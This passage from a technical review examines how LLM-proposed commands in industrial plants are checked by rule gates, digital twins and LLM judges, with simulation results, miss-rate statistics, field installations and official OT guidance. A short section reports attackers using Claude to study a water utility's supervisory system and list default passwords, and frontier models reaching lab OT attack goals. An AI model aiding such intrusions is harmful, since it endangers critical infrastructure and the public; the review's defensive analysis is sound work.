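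There are at least two possible explanations. The plant profile may lack the rule that would have made those proposals inadmissible, which would be a gap in the validator. Or the proposals may have been acceptable in that scenario, in which case the gates worked correctly and the proposals were mislabeled. During a pressure fault, for example, the ledger may hold the evidence required to approve a request to vent the reactor. An engineer would need the eight action records to tell which explanation is right.

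The counts for each gate may also hide faults. If a proposal stops at T0, the test doesn't show whether T1 would have caught it too. Misra and colleagues therefore recommend reporting every failed check alongside the first failed tier.

The other half of the test used good proposals. In each case, a program called an oracle chose the admissible action with the largest predicted safety margin, or escalated to a person if no action kept the plant within its limits. The gates accepted all 20 of its records, which was almost certain because the oracle chose only among admissible actions. The test does confirm that the gates accept a request for help, because the oracle escalated in the four scenarios with lost condenser cooling, where no single action on its list would have kept the plant within its limits.

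Blocking 12 out of 20 can't be compared directly with Schall's recall of 100 per cent, because the two figures count different things. If the eight ADMIT proposals broke no encoded rule, the gates' recall on the failures they cover was also 100 per cent (12 out of 12). A test restricted to covered failures leaves out the proposals that would reveal a missing rule.

### When the rules supply the labels

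The rule evaluator's perfect score, 15 of 15 pairs and 50 of 50 cases, has a similar limitation because Taukoor and colleagues used the evaluator's own rules to decide the correct verdicts. They describe the result as a check that the rules and state are sufficient inputs, and say that it doesn't independently validate safety.

With the earlier notation, V(c, s, R) is the verdict of a rule validator on command c in state s under the rule set R. If the label for each case is also V(c, s, R), then

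share of correct verdicts = 1, for every possible R

If the test labels come from the same rules the validator enforces, the validator will score perfectly even when those rules are wrong. Suppose an engineer means to forbid tank setpoints above 20 litres a minute once the level reaches 900 litres, but types 990. The test includes a command for 60 litres a minute at a level of 940. Under the mistyped rule, the label is "allow" and the validator allows the command, so the test records a correct verdict even though the command would trip the tank in the plant.

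A perfect score of this kind shows that the validator is consistent with its own rules. The test can catch programming errors, such as a reversed comparison, if separate software computes the labels, but it can't find a wrong or missing rule.

Finding missing or wrong rules requires labels that don't come from the rule file. An engineer could run each command in a simulation and label it by whether the simulated plant trips. Someone who has never seen the rule file could label the commands from the operating manual, or the plant could use commands from its own incident records. When the validator's result differs from the label, someone has to find out whether a rule is missing, a rule is wrong or the label is wrong.

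A command's label should also depend on the real plant state, even when the validator receives a faulty reading. If the tank's level sensor reads below the true level, a test that computes the label from that reading would count the validator's wrong approval as correct. Taukoor and colleagues supplied clean, complete and current values, and list stale, partial and noisy ones as untested.

Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the current ADMIT release has no held-out or adversarial cases. For later releases they recommend adding a held-out set and an adversarial set with stale or conflicting evidence, ambiguous procedures, unclear authority and plant conditions close to a limit. They also plan a profile for the Tennessee Eastman process. If they complete it, an engineer could run Schall's proposals for that process through the ADMIT gates and ADMIT's proposals through the plant-diagram validator,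 so that the labels and the rules would come from different people.

### How many misses a perfect score leaves open

Even with independent labels, a small test can miss a serious weakness. Suppose a validator misses a share m of the invalid proposals that arise in practice. If a test draws n of these at random, the chance that it finds no misses is

(1 − m)ⁿ

The largest miss rate that is still plausible is usually taken as the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

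m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Invalid proposals tested, none missed | Largest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 43 | 6.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At most 43 of Schall's crafted proposals were invalid, so the bound for that test is at least 6.7 per cent. If only 30 were invalid, it rises to 9.5 per cent. In the 50 LLM runs, unsafe rates of 10 to 70 per cent imply 5 to 35 unsafe runs in total. If each of those runs contained one invalid proposal and none was missed, the bound is between 8 and 45 per cent.

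What such a miss rate would mean for a plant depends on how often the LLM proposes something unsafe. Suppose an LLM makes 20 proposals a day. At Schall's rates, between 2 and 14 of them would be unsafe. With a miss rate of 6.7 per cent, the validator would let through between

2 × 0.067 = 0.13 and 14 × 0.067 = 0.94

unsafe proposals a day, or from about one a week to nearly one a day. This is the worst case that a perfect score on 43 invalid proposals would leave open, and the true rate could be zero.

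The bound holds only for a random sample, and crafted proposals aren't one. A rule validator gives the same verdict every time it receives the same proposal and state, so its misses aren't random. They occur wherever the rules have a gap, and the miss rate depends on how often real proposals fall into one. If wₖ is the share of invalid proposals in practice that are of type k, and mₖ is the validator's miss rate for that type, the overall miss rate is

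m = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃ + …

Suppose an engineer writes 40 invalid tank commands, ten each for unknown tags, out-of-range setpoints, locked equipment and skipped procedure steps, and the validator rejects them all. A tenth of the LLM's own invalid commands would overfill the tank, and the validator has no rule against that, so its real miss rate is 10 per cent. Treating the 40 commands as a random sample would give an upper bound of about 7 per cent. Testing another thousand commands of the same four types would lower that bound without changing the real miss rate.

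Crafted proposals also tend to repeat one another. Ten commands with different unknown tags probably all go through the same check against the equipment list, so after the first success the other nine add little evidence. The number of different rules a test exercises is often a better measure of its size than the number of proposals.

Crafted cases are still better for looking for a particular fault. To test the rule that limits the inflow from 900 litres, an engineer would choose levels of 899, 900 and 901, which a random sample might not contain. A sample of real proposals is better for estimating the miss rate. A plant could collect one by having the LLM propose commands that are not carried out and having engineers label each one without seeing the validator's result.

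Collecting enough invalid proposals takes a long time if the LLM rarely makes them. To bring the upper bound on the validator's miss rate down to 0.1 per cent, the validator has to catch about 3,000 invalid proposals without missing any. If 70 per cent of proposals are invalid, the engineers have to label about 4,300 to find that many. If 10 per cent are invalid, they have to label 30,000, which would take more than four years at 20 proposals a day.

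## Experiments in simulated plants

In closed-loop testing, researchers connect the LLM and its validator to a simulated process, carry out every command the validator accepts, and record how the process responds. Engineers call it closed-loop because each command changes the measurements behind the next one. Researchers can then see what happens to the plant when the validator rejects a command that would have helped, or when several acceptable commands add up to a bad result. A test with prepared commands can't show these effects because it only records whether the validator accepts each command.

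### Twenty faults in an acetone plant

In OperAItor, Vyas and Mercangöz used this method to compare five ways of checking an LLM's commands. Their simulated plant turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen in a heated reactor. The hydrogen leaves through a vent, and the liquid goes to a distillation column, which separates the acetone from the remaining isopropanol. Vapour from the top of the column condenses and collects in a vessel called the reflux drum. Part of this liquid returns to the column as reflux, and the rest leaves as product. Five of the plant's pumps have a standby. The safety system has eleven protective functions, six of which stop the whole plant.

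The plant is hypothetical. Industry normally runs this reaction in a gas at much higher temperatures, and the researchers altered the reaction rate so that it would work in a liquid at about 63 °C.

The researchers built 20 scenarios from ten faults, including failed pumps, restricted valves, a pressure sensor that reads low, a loss of condenser cooling and a leaking drum. Ten scenarios have one fault, seven have two and three have three. The first fault always begins at minute 10. The researchers first ran each scenario with no LLM and left the faults in place to see when the plant would stop, which it did in 18 of the 20. In the main tests of those 18, they kept the faults active for at least ten minutes beyond the time the plant had stopped, so an LLM couldn't succeed by simply waiting.

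Statistical software detects the fault, and a diagnosis step ranks the likely causes. A rule-based version of this step ranked a true fault first in 14 of the 20 scenarios, and GPT-5 nano did so in 15. Both always ranked one in the top three. The LLM then proposes up to three commands, such as changing a setpoint, reducing production or starting a standby pump. Software rejects unknown commands and out-of-range setpoints before the proposal reaches any validator.

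### Five ways of checking the commands

The five arrangements were:

- **No validator:** the first executable proposal takes effect.
- **LLM judge:** a second call to the same LLM approves or rejects the proposal.
- **Digital twin:** a simulation forecasts the next 30 minutes.
- **Rule gates:** ADMIT tiers T0 to T3 check the record, the evidence, the hazard, and the LLM's authority and procedure.
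- **Rule gates with forecast:** tier T4 adds a 30-minute simulation.

The LLM had up to four attempts at each decision. If all four failed, the judge and both versions of the gates sent no new command. The twin accepted a proposal only if the forecast showed a full recovery lasting at least two minutes. If no proposal met that standard, the twin compared the proposals with doing nothing. It ranked a forecast without a trip above one with a trip, and a late trip above an early one. If the best proposal beat doing nothing, the software applied it. In one set of runs, the twin accepted the first proposal in only 3 per cent of decisions, so most decisions depended on later attempts or this fallback.

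Vyas and Mercangöz also used two decision schedules. On the repeated schedule, which they tried only with GPT-5 nano, the LLM could act every five minutes while the fault lasted. On the event-driven schedule, it acted once, and again only after a new top-priority alarm or pump failure. The event-driven runs also used a different diagnosis method and included fuller reasons for rejections, so comparing the schedules can't isolate the effect of timing.

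Each combination ran once per scenario, for a total of 500 runs. The table gives the number of plant stops out of 20, with the average seconds per decision in brackets.

| LLM and schedule | No validator | LLM judge | Digital twin | Rule gates | Rule gates with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated | 9 (21) | 11 (29) | 5 (167) | 5 (42) | 6 (143) |
| GPT-5 nano, event-driven | 7 (8) | 6 (20) | 7 (118) | 5 (28) | 7 (99) |
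| Qwen3 8B, event-driven | 7 (66) | 7 (96) | 7 (336) | 8 (219) | 7 (398) |
| Mistral 7B, event-driven | 7 (76) | 7 (66) | 7 (405) | 7 (196) | 7 (361) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, event-driven | 13 (138) | 15 (164) | 12 (109) | 7 (90) | 9 (191) |

### Where validation helped and where it didn't

For the three larger models on the event-driven schedule, most of the improvement came from letting an LLM act at all. Without any validator, they reduced stops from 18 to 7. Many of the recoveries were simple, such as starting the standby when a pump failed. Adding a validator changed the total by at most two stops, and did not change it for Mistral.

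These larger models may have left the validators little to improve. The four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling and the three with a leaking drum were difficult in almost every arrangement. The offline test found that no single command on the list could keep the plant within its limits after a cooling loss. If the larger models recovered the other scenarios unaided, similar totals don't show that the validators are equally good. Every stop also counts as a failure, although a controlled shutdown may be the right response to a cooling loss.

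Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, improved most with the rule gates. Its stops fell from 13 to 7. Blocking dangerous commands probably doesn't explain the drop, because in the four scenarios with a single failed pump, the unvalidated version did nothing, while the gated version started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the required action record and the rejection messages guided the model towards a usable command. The gated versions also used an LLM to plan the response, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the gates from that of the planning.

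The LLM judge increased the number of stops from 13 to 15 for Llama and from 9 to 11 for GPT-5 nano on the repeated schedule. It approved some proposals that preceded trips and rejected others that might have helped. The rule gates added one stop for Qwen. Adding a forecast to the gates raised the number of stops in three of the five rows and lowered it in one. The extra stops probably occurred because each additional check can refuse a useful command, and after four refusals the plant receives no help.

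On the repeated schedule, the twin and the rule gates each reduced GPT-5 nano's stops from 9 to 5. In one of these scenarios, the hydrogen vent gradually lost capacity, and the unvalidated LLM kept lowering production and changing the pressure setpoint, which eventually drained the reflux drum in a different part of the plant. The plant stopped at about minute 237, nearly 50 minutes after the fault had ended. With the judge, it stopped at about minute 246. Under the benchmark's timing rule, the run with the judge would have ended at minute 248, so a slightly slower decline would have counted as a success.

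### The leaking drum

A single command did even more damage in the scenario with a leaking reflux drum. In normal operation, the condenser supplies the drum with about 153 kilomoles of liquid an hour (a kilomole is a chemist's measure of amount). About 80 return to the column and 73 leave as product. At minute 10, the drum begins to leak 100 kilomoles an hour. If the other flows stay the same, its contents change at

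153 − 80 − 73 − 100 = −100 kilomoles an hour

The drum's level controller responds to a low level by reducing the product flow. Even with that flow at zero, the drum would still lose

153 − 80 − 0 − 100 = −27 kilomoles an hour

The controller can therefore slow the loss but not stop it. Without an LLM, the level reached its lower limit and the plant stopped at about minute 46.

GPT-5 nano, running without a validator, lowered the level setpoint. This made the drum empty faster, even though it brought the target closer to the falling level. The controller restricts the product flow only when the level is below the setpoint, so the lower setpoint let more product out. The plant stopped at about minute 23, which was 13 minutes after the leak began rather than 36.

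This command, like the tank's overfill command, named a real controller and a permitted value. Only a forecast, or a rule written for a leaking drum, would have stopped it.

In the run with the digital twin, the software chose a proposal that reduced production and raised the temperature setpoint at the top of the column. Reflux cools the top of the column, so a higher setpoint means less liquid has to leave the drum. In the simplified sum above, with no product flow, cutting the reflux by 27 kilomoles an hour would balance the drum. The real balance is more complicated because lower production also reduces the supply from the condenser. The drum level stayed above its limit until the leak ended at about minute 56.

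Vyas and Mercangöz repeated six failed scenarios after adding descriptions of the control loops, an operating manual or an account of the plant's dynamics to the prompt. None of these additions consistently improved the results. In several trials, GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini kept proposing more reflux while the drum was draining.

### The cost of a slow decision

The simulated plant stood still while the LLM and the validator worked, so a slow decision did no harm. In a running plant it could. When the reflux pump fails, the plant stops 6.9 minutes later. In a separate monitoring test, the software took two minutes to confirm this fault, which leaves

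(6.9 − 2.0) × 60 = 294 seconds

for the decision and the recovery. Qwen and Mistral took longer than that on average with the digital twin, and also with the gates and forecast. A pump failure may need a quicker decision than the average fault, but there would be little time to spare. GPT-5 nano with the rule gates took 28 seconds.

The delay comes mainly from the simulations and from slow LLM calls on local hardware. For GPT-5 nano with the twin, the simulations took 117 of the 147 minutes spent on decisions. The other models ran on a local graphics processor, where a single LLM call took between 22 and 115 seconds. A faster computer would shorten both. GPT-5 nano, which was hosted, cost only $1.58 for all 100 event-driven runs, although the gates with forecast used about nine times as many tokens as the setup with no validator.

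### How far to trust the comparison

With one run per case, small differences may be due to chance. Suppose two arrangements are equally good, so that when their results differ, either is equally likely to be the one that stopped. If their results differ in two scenarios, the chance that both favour the same arrangement, giving a difference of two stops, is 2 × 0.5², or 50 per cent. Llama's improvement of six stops with the rule gates is harder to attribute to chance. If the results differed in exactly six scenarios, the chance that all six would favour the same arrangement is 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3 per cent. If they differed in more than six, some favoured the unvalidated version, and the evidence is weaker.

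*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026), which studies a different distillation plant, addresses part of this problem through pre-registration. The researchers fixed the statistical comparison before running it, so they couldn't choose a favourable one afterwards. They also report the failures of their own twin-based gate as results. One is "onset invisibility", which presumably means that a forecast made as a disturbance begins does not yet include it.

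The twin in OperAItor was an exact copy of the simulated plant, so it already contained the leak. A real twin would have to infer the leak from measurements, and if it missed the leak, it might forecast that a lower level setpoint was harmless. The leaking-drum result therefore shows what a perfect model can do but is weak evidence of how an ordinary one would perform.

All four LLMs were small, and a stronger model might propose better commands and change the ranking of the validators. Because both researchers also helped to develop ADMIT, an independent group should repeat the comparison. The researchers have published the simulator and the records of every run, and they report the results that don't favour the gates, such as Qwen's extra stop.

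### Earlier experiments with retries

*Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early version of this design by the same two researchers. One LLM call proposed settings for a small desktop heater, another checked them, and a third revised the request after a rejection.

The next version, *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025), had two separate tasks. In the first, LLMs planned a recovery from a faulty operating mode to the normal one using a finite-state machine, which lists a plant's modes and the permitted moves between them. For example, `{0: [1, 2], 1: [2], 2: [0]}` means that the plant can go from mode 0 to mode 1 or 2. Software checked every move in the proposed route, and the LLM had up to five retries.

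GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini found a valid route every time, including in machines with 25 modes and 300 moves. On machines of that size, a small Llama model succeeded at the first attempt in 25 per cent of cases and after retries in 30 per cent. On retries, it mostly repeated routes it had already tried, although the new prompt included an instruction to avoid them. The machines were random and did not come from a real plant. The experiment is evidence about LLMs and retries, but it gives no reason to prefer an LLM for this task, because an ordinary search algorithm would have solved every case exactly.

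The second task was to hold the average temperature of two heaters while a fan cooled one of them. The researchers compared the LLMs with a conventional PID controller, which extends proportional-integral control with a term for how fast the error is changing. On the physical heaters, the average error was 0.76 degrees for the PID controller and 1.03 for GPT-3.5. In simulation, the errors were 0.21 and 0.62, so the LLM's was about three times as large, though the researchers call the performance similar. The LLMs also forecast temperatures poorly. In one example, the prediction was 3.3 degrees too high after only 30 seconds.

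The tests on physical heaters show that pausing a simulation while the LLM decides can reduce retries as well as delays. A decision took 34 seconds on average on the real equipment and 12 seconds in a simulation that waited for the LLM. While the LLM revised a rejected proposal, the real heaters kept running on the previous command, so the temperatures no longer matched those the proposal was based on. This mismatch led to more retries and longer delays. An LLM might have the same problem in a version of the acetone plant that kept running while it decided.

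After a fixed number of attempts, the retry loop in this heater experiment applied the best available setting, even if no proposal had passed. The later tutorial by Vyas and colleagues fixes this by applying only accepted actions.

### Mixing tanks and a cooled reactor

*From Detection to Action* tests a combination of planning, simulation and retries on two simulated processes, with ten runs per fault for each of two LLMs. In the first process, four connected tanks fill and empty in a fixed order. Across five faults, GPT-4.1-mini recovered in all 50 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 41. The published totals are 60 of 60 and 51 of 60, presumably because they include ten runs without a fault.

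GPT-4o-mini never left out a pump or valve that the plan required, but when a pump was degraded, it often switched on that pump as well as the correct equipment. The researchers propose a stricter schema for each plan that lists only the equipment the plan allows. A token mask could then exclude the degraded pump, if the plan was right. When a sensor was faulty, the plan was often wrong, and GPT-4o-mini carried it out correctly.

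The second process was a chemical reactor with conventional controllers. A run counted as a success if a command from the LLM passed validation, and as a failure if it ended in the fallback, even if the reactor kept working. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. Because of how success was defined, these rates aren't comparable with the plant stops in OperAItor.

The hardest fault for GPT-4o-mini was a cooling valve stuck nearly shut. The model succeeded on the first attempt in four of ten runs and failed all five attempts in the other six. If each attempt had an independent 60 per cent chance of failing, only about 8 per cent of runs (0.6⁵) would have failed all five, so the cause evidently persisted from one attempt to the next. GPT-4.1-mini received the same kind of feedback and solved all ten cases, typically after about two retries.

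An average run took between 33 and 52 seconds, depending on the process and the LLM. A single LLM call took only two or three seconds; retrieving plant data, simulation, validation and retries took up the rest. The researchers consider this acceptable for slow processes but not for equipment that must respond within milliseconds.

### LLM operators under a selector

All these systems test a proposal and then accept or reject it. In *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, Nogueira and Skogestad (2026) instead let several LLM operators, one per control loop, propose values at once and use a fixed rule to choose between them. The rule comes from conventional process control, where a MIN selector passes on the lowest of several requests and a MAX selector the highest.

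On the tank, one operator might look after production and request an inlet flow of 60 litres a minute, while another looks after the level and requests 20. A MIN selector sends the lower request, 20, to the valve. The production operator can't change this by arguing, because the selector compares only the numbers.

Nogueira and Skogestad conclude that the system resolves every conflict between constraints deterministically, whatever the LLMs write. The resulting value can still be unsafe. If the level operator wrongly requests 50, the selector sends 50, and the tank trips after five minutes. The selector protects the plant from the production operator only if the level operator's request is correct. An ordinary level controller in that position would be easier to verify.

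They tested the design on the ventilation of a simulated dairy barn over four days. The operators were copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, which ran on a consumer graphics card and acted every five minutes. The system recorded each decision with a written reason. In a second version, another LLM replaced the fixed rule and worked at a slower pace. The guarantee of deterministic resolution seems to apply only to the version with the fixed rule.

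### An LLM that can answer only 0 or 1

A schema can limit an LLM to two possible outputs. In one simulation, an LLM controlled the heater of an oven with a target of 150 °C and a tolerance of 10 degrees. A conventional relay switches the heater on at the lower threshold and off at the upper one, and leaves it unchanged in between. The LLM received this rule in plain English, along with the temperature and the last action, and had to answer with a single token, 0 for off or 1 for on. After several invalid answers, the coded relay would have taken over.

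The LLM made the same choices as the relay, and both switched the heater 20 times. With noise added to the temperature readings, the LLM switched it 21 times. When the researchers replaced the rule with a single threshold at 150 °C, the number rose to 58, which would wear out a real switch much sooner.

The schema guaranteed only that the answer was usable. Switching the heater on at 200 °C would also have passed, so the correct behaviour depended on the LLM following the written rule. The relay never took over in this run, which matters for the comparison because an LLM that failed at every step would still have matched the relay perfectly. The result shows that an LLM can carry out a simple rule on a slow process, but the coded relay does the same job without the delay.

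### What simulations and verdict tests can each find

A closed-loop simulation shows what happens after a validator refuses a command. Rejecting a doubtful request to start a standby pump may count as correct in a verdict test, but in the acetone plant it could lead to a stop within minutes. A simulation also shows how rejections affect the LLM's next proposal, whether a fix in one unit causes problems in another, and how commands combine over several hours. For example, each of the commands that drained the reflux drum during the vent fault might have looked reasonable on its own.

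A verdict test is better for finding out which check failed. Mistral had seven stops in every arrangement, which could mean that the validators made no difference, or that they prevented some stops and caused others. Only the individual verdicts can show which explanation is right. A verdict test is also easy to repeat after every change to the rules.

Some errors have no effect in a simulation. If the LLM opened the tank's locked inlet, the run would count as a success because the simulation leaves out the technician. A verdict test would record the approval as a miss if its labels account for the lock.

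Engineers could combine the two methods by saving the plant state whenever a validator refuses a command. They could restart the simulation twice from that state, once with the refused command and once without it. If the plant keeps running only with the command, the refusal led to the shutdown. An engineer would still need to check whether the command broke a rule that protects something the simulation leaves out.

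## Working installations and official guidance

Reports from real equipment usually describe one site and a few runs, because engineers can't restart a working plant from a saved state or break its pumps on purpose to compare validators. But these reports show where engineers put the checks on a working system and which failures they hadn't planned for.

### A coating machine that takes spoken commands

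*Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (Hofmann, Piechulek et al., 2025) describes an LLM connected to a machine that sprays polymer onto cable bundles. A robot arm moves the nozzle along the bundle, and a PLC runs the process. The connection uses OPC UA, an industrial communication standard that gives each PLC variable an identifier so other software can read or change it.

Suppose the operator asks the machine to start at 20 per cent higher speed:

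1. Speech recognition software turns the recording into text.
2. The LLM chooses from functions that read a variable, write a value, or adjust a value by an amount or a percentage. Here it adjusts the speed and writes "Apply Coating" to a variable that starts jobs.
3. Ordinary software runs these functions and changes the values in the PLC.
4. The PLC recognises "Apply Coating" as one of its predefined sequences and sends the robot the job number.
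5. The LLM receives the results and composes a reply, which the machine speaks aloud.

A schema describes the functions and their arguments, but as Taukoor and colleagues point out, the architecture has no safety check between the model and the controller. The LLM can read each parameter's minimum and maximum, but this doesn't ensure that its outputs stay within them. Hofmann and colleagues write that safety levels or human approval could be added.

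The accuracy test used a separate PLC with four variables: a motor speed, a temperature and two text fields. Five LLMs each received 50 typed commands. GPT-5 mini carried out 49 correctly, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano 48 each, and two open models 45 each. The 15 failed commands contained 16 errors.

| Error | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign | Told to reduce the speed by 10, the LLM raised it by 10 | 9 |
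| Function run twice | Told to raise the speed by 20, it raised it by 40 | 3 |
| Verb misread | Told to "drop" the speed 5, it set the speed to 5 | 2 |
| Wrong function | Told to adjust the speed to 30, it added 30 | 1 |
| No action | It asked the operator to confirm its interpretation | 1 |

A range check would miss many of these errors, because a speed that is slightly too high is often still permitted. Separate functions for increases and decreases, each accepting only positive amounts, could prevent errors caused by a missing minus sign. A function that writes the final value can run twice without harm, whereas repeated adjustments add up. The software could also show the old and new values and wait for the operator to confirm. The coating machine's spoken reply comes too late for such confirmation, because the LLM composes it while the robot is already carrying out the job.

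GPT-5 mini's only failure in 50 commands was the request for confirmation, so it made no wrong changes. On a real machine, asking was probably better than guessing. With only 50 commands tested, its true rate of wrong changes could still plausibly be as high as about 5.8 per cent.

These figures don't apply to the coating machine, which uses a different LLM and adds speech recognition. The evidence from the machine itself is a demonstration in which it coated a bundle, cleaned its nozzle, and coated again at a higher speed and over a greater length. This shows that spoken commands can run such a machine, but it doesn't provide an error rate.

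### A cleaning system with a read-only assistant

Beverage plants clean their pipes and tanks without dismantling them, by pumping rinse water, an alkaline solution and a sanitiser through them in a fixed sequence. *Hybrid AI and LLM-Enabled Agent-Based Real-Time Decision Support Architecture* (González-Potes, Martínez-Castro and colleagues, 2026) describes adding an LLM to such a system at the VivaWild Beverages plant and monitoring it over six months. The LLM can read processed measurements and answer operators' questions, but it can't send a command or change a cleaning programme. The engineers didn't have to alter the PLC's program.

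A separate program, the deterministic supervisor, applies fixed rules to label the process as normal, warning or critical. It also raises alarms and can order an emergency stop. The design allows the supervisor less than 100 milliseconds per evaluation, while the LLM may take a second or two. A wrong or missing answer from the LLM doesn't affect the labels or alarms. The read-only limit covers the LLM but not the whole chat window, where operators can also start a cleaning run. Other software sorts these requests and passes them to the program that controls the runs, so a sorting error is a separate risk.

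An operator can still act on a wrong answer. González-Potes and colleagues compared some of the LLM's figures with the recorded data and found a median error below 3 per cent, but up to half of those figures could have much larger errors. Nobody systematically checked the thousands of other answers. A wrong explanation is harder to detect than a wrong number. If the LLM gives a worn pump as the cause of low flow, someone has to inspect the pump to check. The researchers leave a systematic comparison with maintenance records to later work.

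They analysed three of the 24 runs they had monitored, chosen for contrast. In the alkaline wash, the process stayed within its specified ranges throughout the first run, for 75 per cent of the second and for almost none of the third. The supervisor's labels agreed with those ranges in about 98 per cent of the alkaline samples. This agreement measures how closely the supervisor follows the plant's ranges and does not test whether the ranges are right.

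In the final rinse of the third run, the label changed about ten times a minute as readings crossed their limits. Operators could easily start to ignore it. The researchers suggest hysteresis, which sets different thresholds for entering and leaving a state. Critical alerts in that run came a median of 35 to 36 seconds after the problem began, despite the 100-millisecond evaluations, because the supervisor waits to see whether a deviation lasts. The researchers consider this delay acceptable for a slow cleaning process. At 40 litres a minute, a tank would gain 24 litres in 36 seconds.

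The plant cleans one to three times a day, so 24 runs are a small part of six months' operation. The runs show that a read-only LLM can work alongside an old control system without disturbing it. The researchers haven't yet tested whether operators make better decisions with it than with their usual screens.

### Shift logs with empty sections

Some LLM output never goes to a controller but still affects how people run a plant. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that turned operators' shift logs into structured summaries. The next crew, a compliance dashboard and an audit trail all relied on certain sections being present. Every summary was valid JSON, but none met the data contract, which required content in every section. Some sections lacked their subfields and others held empty lists, so an incoming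 crew might find no record of events or unfinished tasks even after a busy shift.

A schema validator that checked the finished text exposed the failure. A stricter schema under a token mask could have forced the LLM to put an entry in every list, but the LLM might then have invented one on a quiet shift. The engineers instead checked whether the value of each output field already existed in the log. More than half did, including timestamps, severity levels and operators' descriptions.

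In the new design, software copies these values directly. The LLM makes only the remaining judgements, such as how to classify an event, and labels each one with a log entry number. Software then merges the judgements with the copied values. If the LLM returns a different value for a copied field, the software keeps the original and records the discrepancy. Finally, the LLM links each conclusion in the summary to its source records. Microsoft calls this step the newest and least validated part of the design.

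At first, 47 per cent of the new design's summaries met the contract on 15 synthetic shift logs. Every failure came from a shift in which the operator had recorded no system conditions. The engineers changed the software to write an entry stating what it had examined and that it had found nothing. Compliance rose to 73 per cent and then to 100 per cent, so the improvement came from ordinary code, not a better LLM. Compliance held when they switched to another model.

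The engineers used the synthetic logs to find the faults, so the final score doesn't measure performance on new cases. The score also measures only whether the required content is present, so a summary still meets the contract if the LLM files a leaking valve under the wrong heading. The case is good evidence that valid JSON can be useless, but weak evidence about how often the redesigned system would fail on real logs.

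### Attacks in 2026

Attackers have also used LLMs against industrial sites. Although these incidents aren't failures of a plant's own LLM, they matter for containment because a gateway's guarantee holds only if no other route leads to the equipment.

Attackers entered the office network of a water utility near Monterrey, Mexico, between December 2025 and February 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*, they used Claude to study documentation for the utility's supervisory system and to list default and known passwords. They failed to break into the control system. Dragos, the security company that investigated, found no sign that they had set out to attack industrial equipment, which the LLM had helped them identify.

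The consultancy Booz Allen tested newer models on an isolated industrial network in its laboratory. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), the models reached all eight attack goals, mostly by using default passwords and the devices' own protocols. One model found a gateway with open, authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every PLC it had identified. A poorly protected gateway built to contain an LLM could give an attacker the same access. Local protection sometimes helped, as when one controller at first refused a stop command and when a local setting blocked a remote motor start in one run. The test rules required human approval before any physical action.

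Attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states and stopped a British gas-turbine plant for four days during the six months before that report. Help Net Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed these incidents to AI. However, TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* reports that US agencies have warned of an active campaign using AI-generated malware against Siemens PLCs. The agencies' advice includes isolating PLCs from the internet, which also removes one way to bypass a gateway.

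### The joint guidance of December 2025

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the main official document on this subject. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this voluntary guidance with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology (OT) means the systems that monitor or control physical processes.

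The agencies' clearest statement about LLMs is that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for OT. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone and that it can produce plausible but false information. The agencies use "safety" to mean preventing physical harm, not cybersecurity.

The statement doesn't forbid an LLM from proposing ordinary setpoints. On the tank, choosing an inlet flow of 25 litres a minute is an operating decision, while whether to disable the trip at 950 litres is a safety decision. But an ordinary setpoint can still lead to a trip, as the overfill command shows. Other equipment can handle the safety decisions only if it works whatever the LLM does.

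For active control, the agencies advise limiting what AI does without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice. They also recommend:

- mechanisms that return the process to conventional automation or manual control, with set thresholds for doing so
- sending data out of the control network instead of giving an AI system permanent access to it
- logging the AI's actions under an identity distinct from people and other machines
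- testing away from production first, and later with real hardware in the test
- training operators to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration sensors or their own senses

The beverage plant's LLM comes close to following this advice because it can't act on the process. The coating machine follows it less closely because, although a person starts every action, nobody approves the LLM's interpretation before it takes effect. The most common error in the accuracy test was misinterpreting the direction of a speed change.

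Human approval has drawbacks too. CISA and its partners warn that operators may come to depend on AI and lose the skills they need when it fails. False alarms from an AI system can also distract them. An operator who has approved hundreds of sensible proposals may not look closely at the next one.

### Safety and security standards

The agencies note that international AI standards are mostly written for office and business systems, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants. They list three documents on securing AI models and their data from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, and advise operators to judge how far these apply to their equipment. A plant that installs an LLM therefore still depends on the general standards for industrial safety and security.

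IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, and IEC 61511 covers safety instrumented systems in the process industries. Both use four safety integrity levels. For a function that acts only occasionally, such as the tank's trip, level 1 means it fails between 1 and 10 per cent of the times it is needed. Level 2 means between 0.1 and 1 per cent, and each further level is ten times stricter. The standards also set requirements for how engineers design, test and maintain the function, so a low failure rate in a trial isn't enough.

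An LLM judge would have great difficulty meeting such requirements, since nobody can derive its verdict from a specification. A rule validator is a better candidate, but one that runs as an ordinary gateway program doesn't qualify just because it is deterministic. The plant has to be safe without the validator unless engineers develop and assess it as a safety function.

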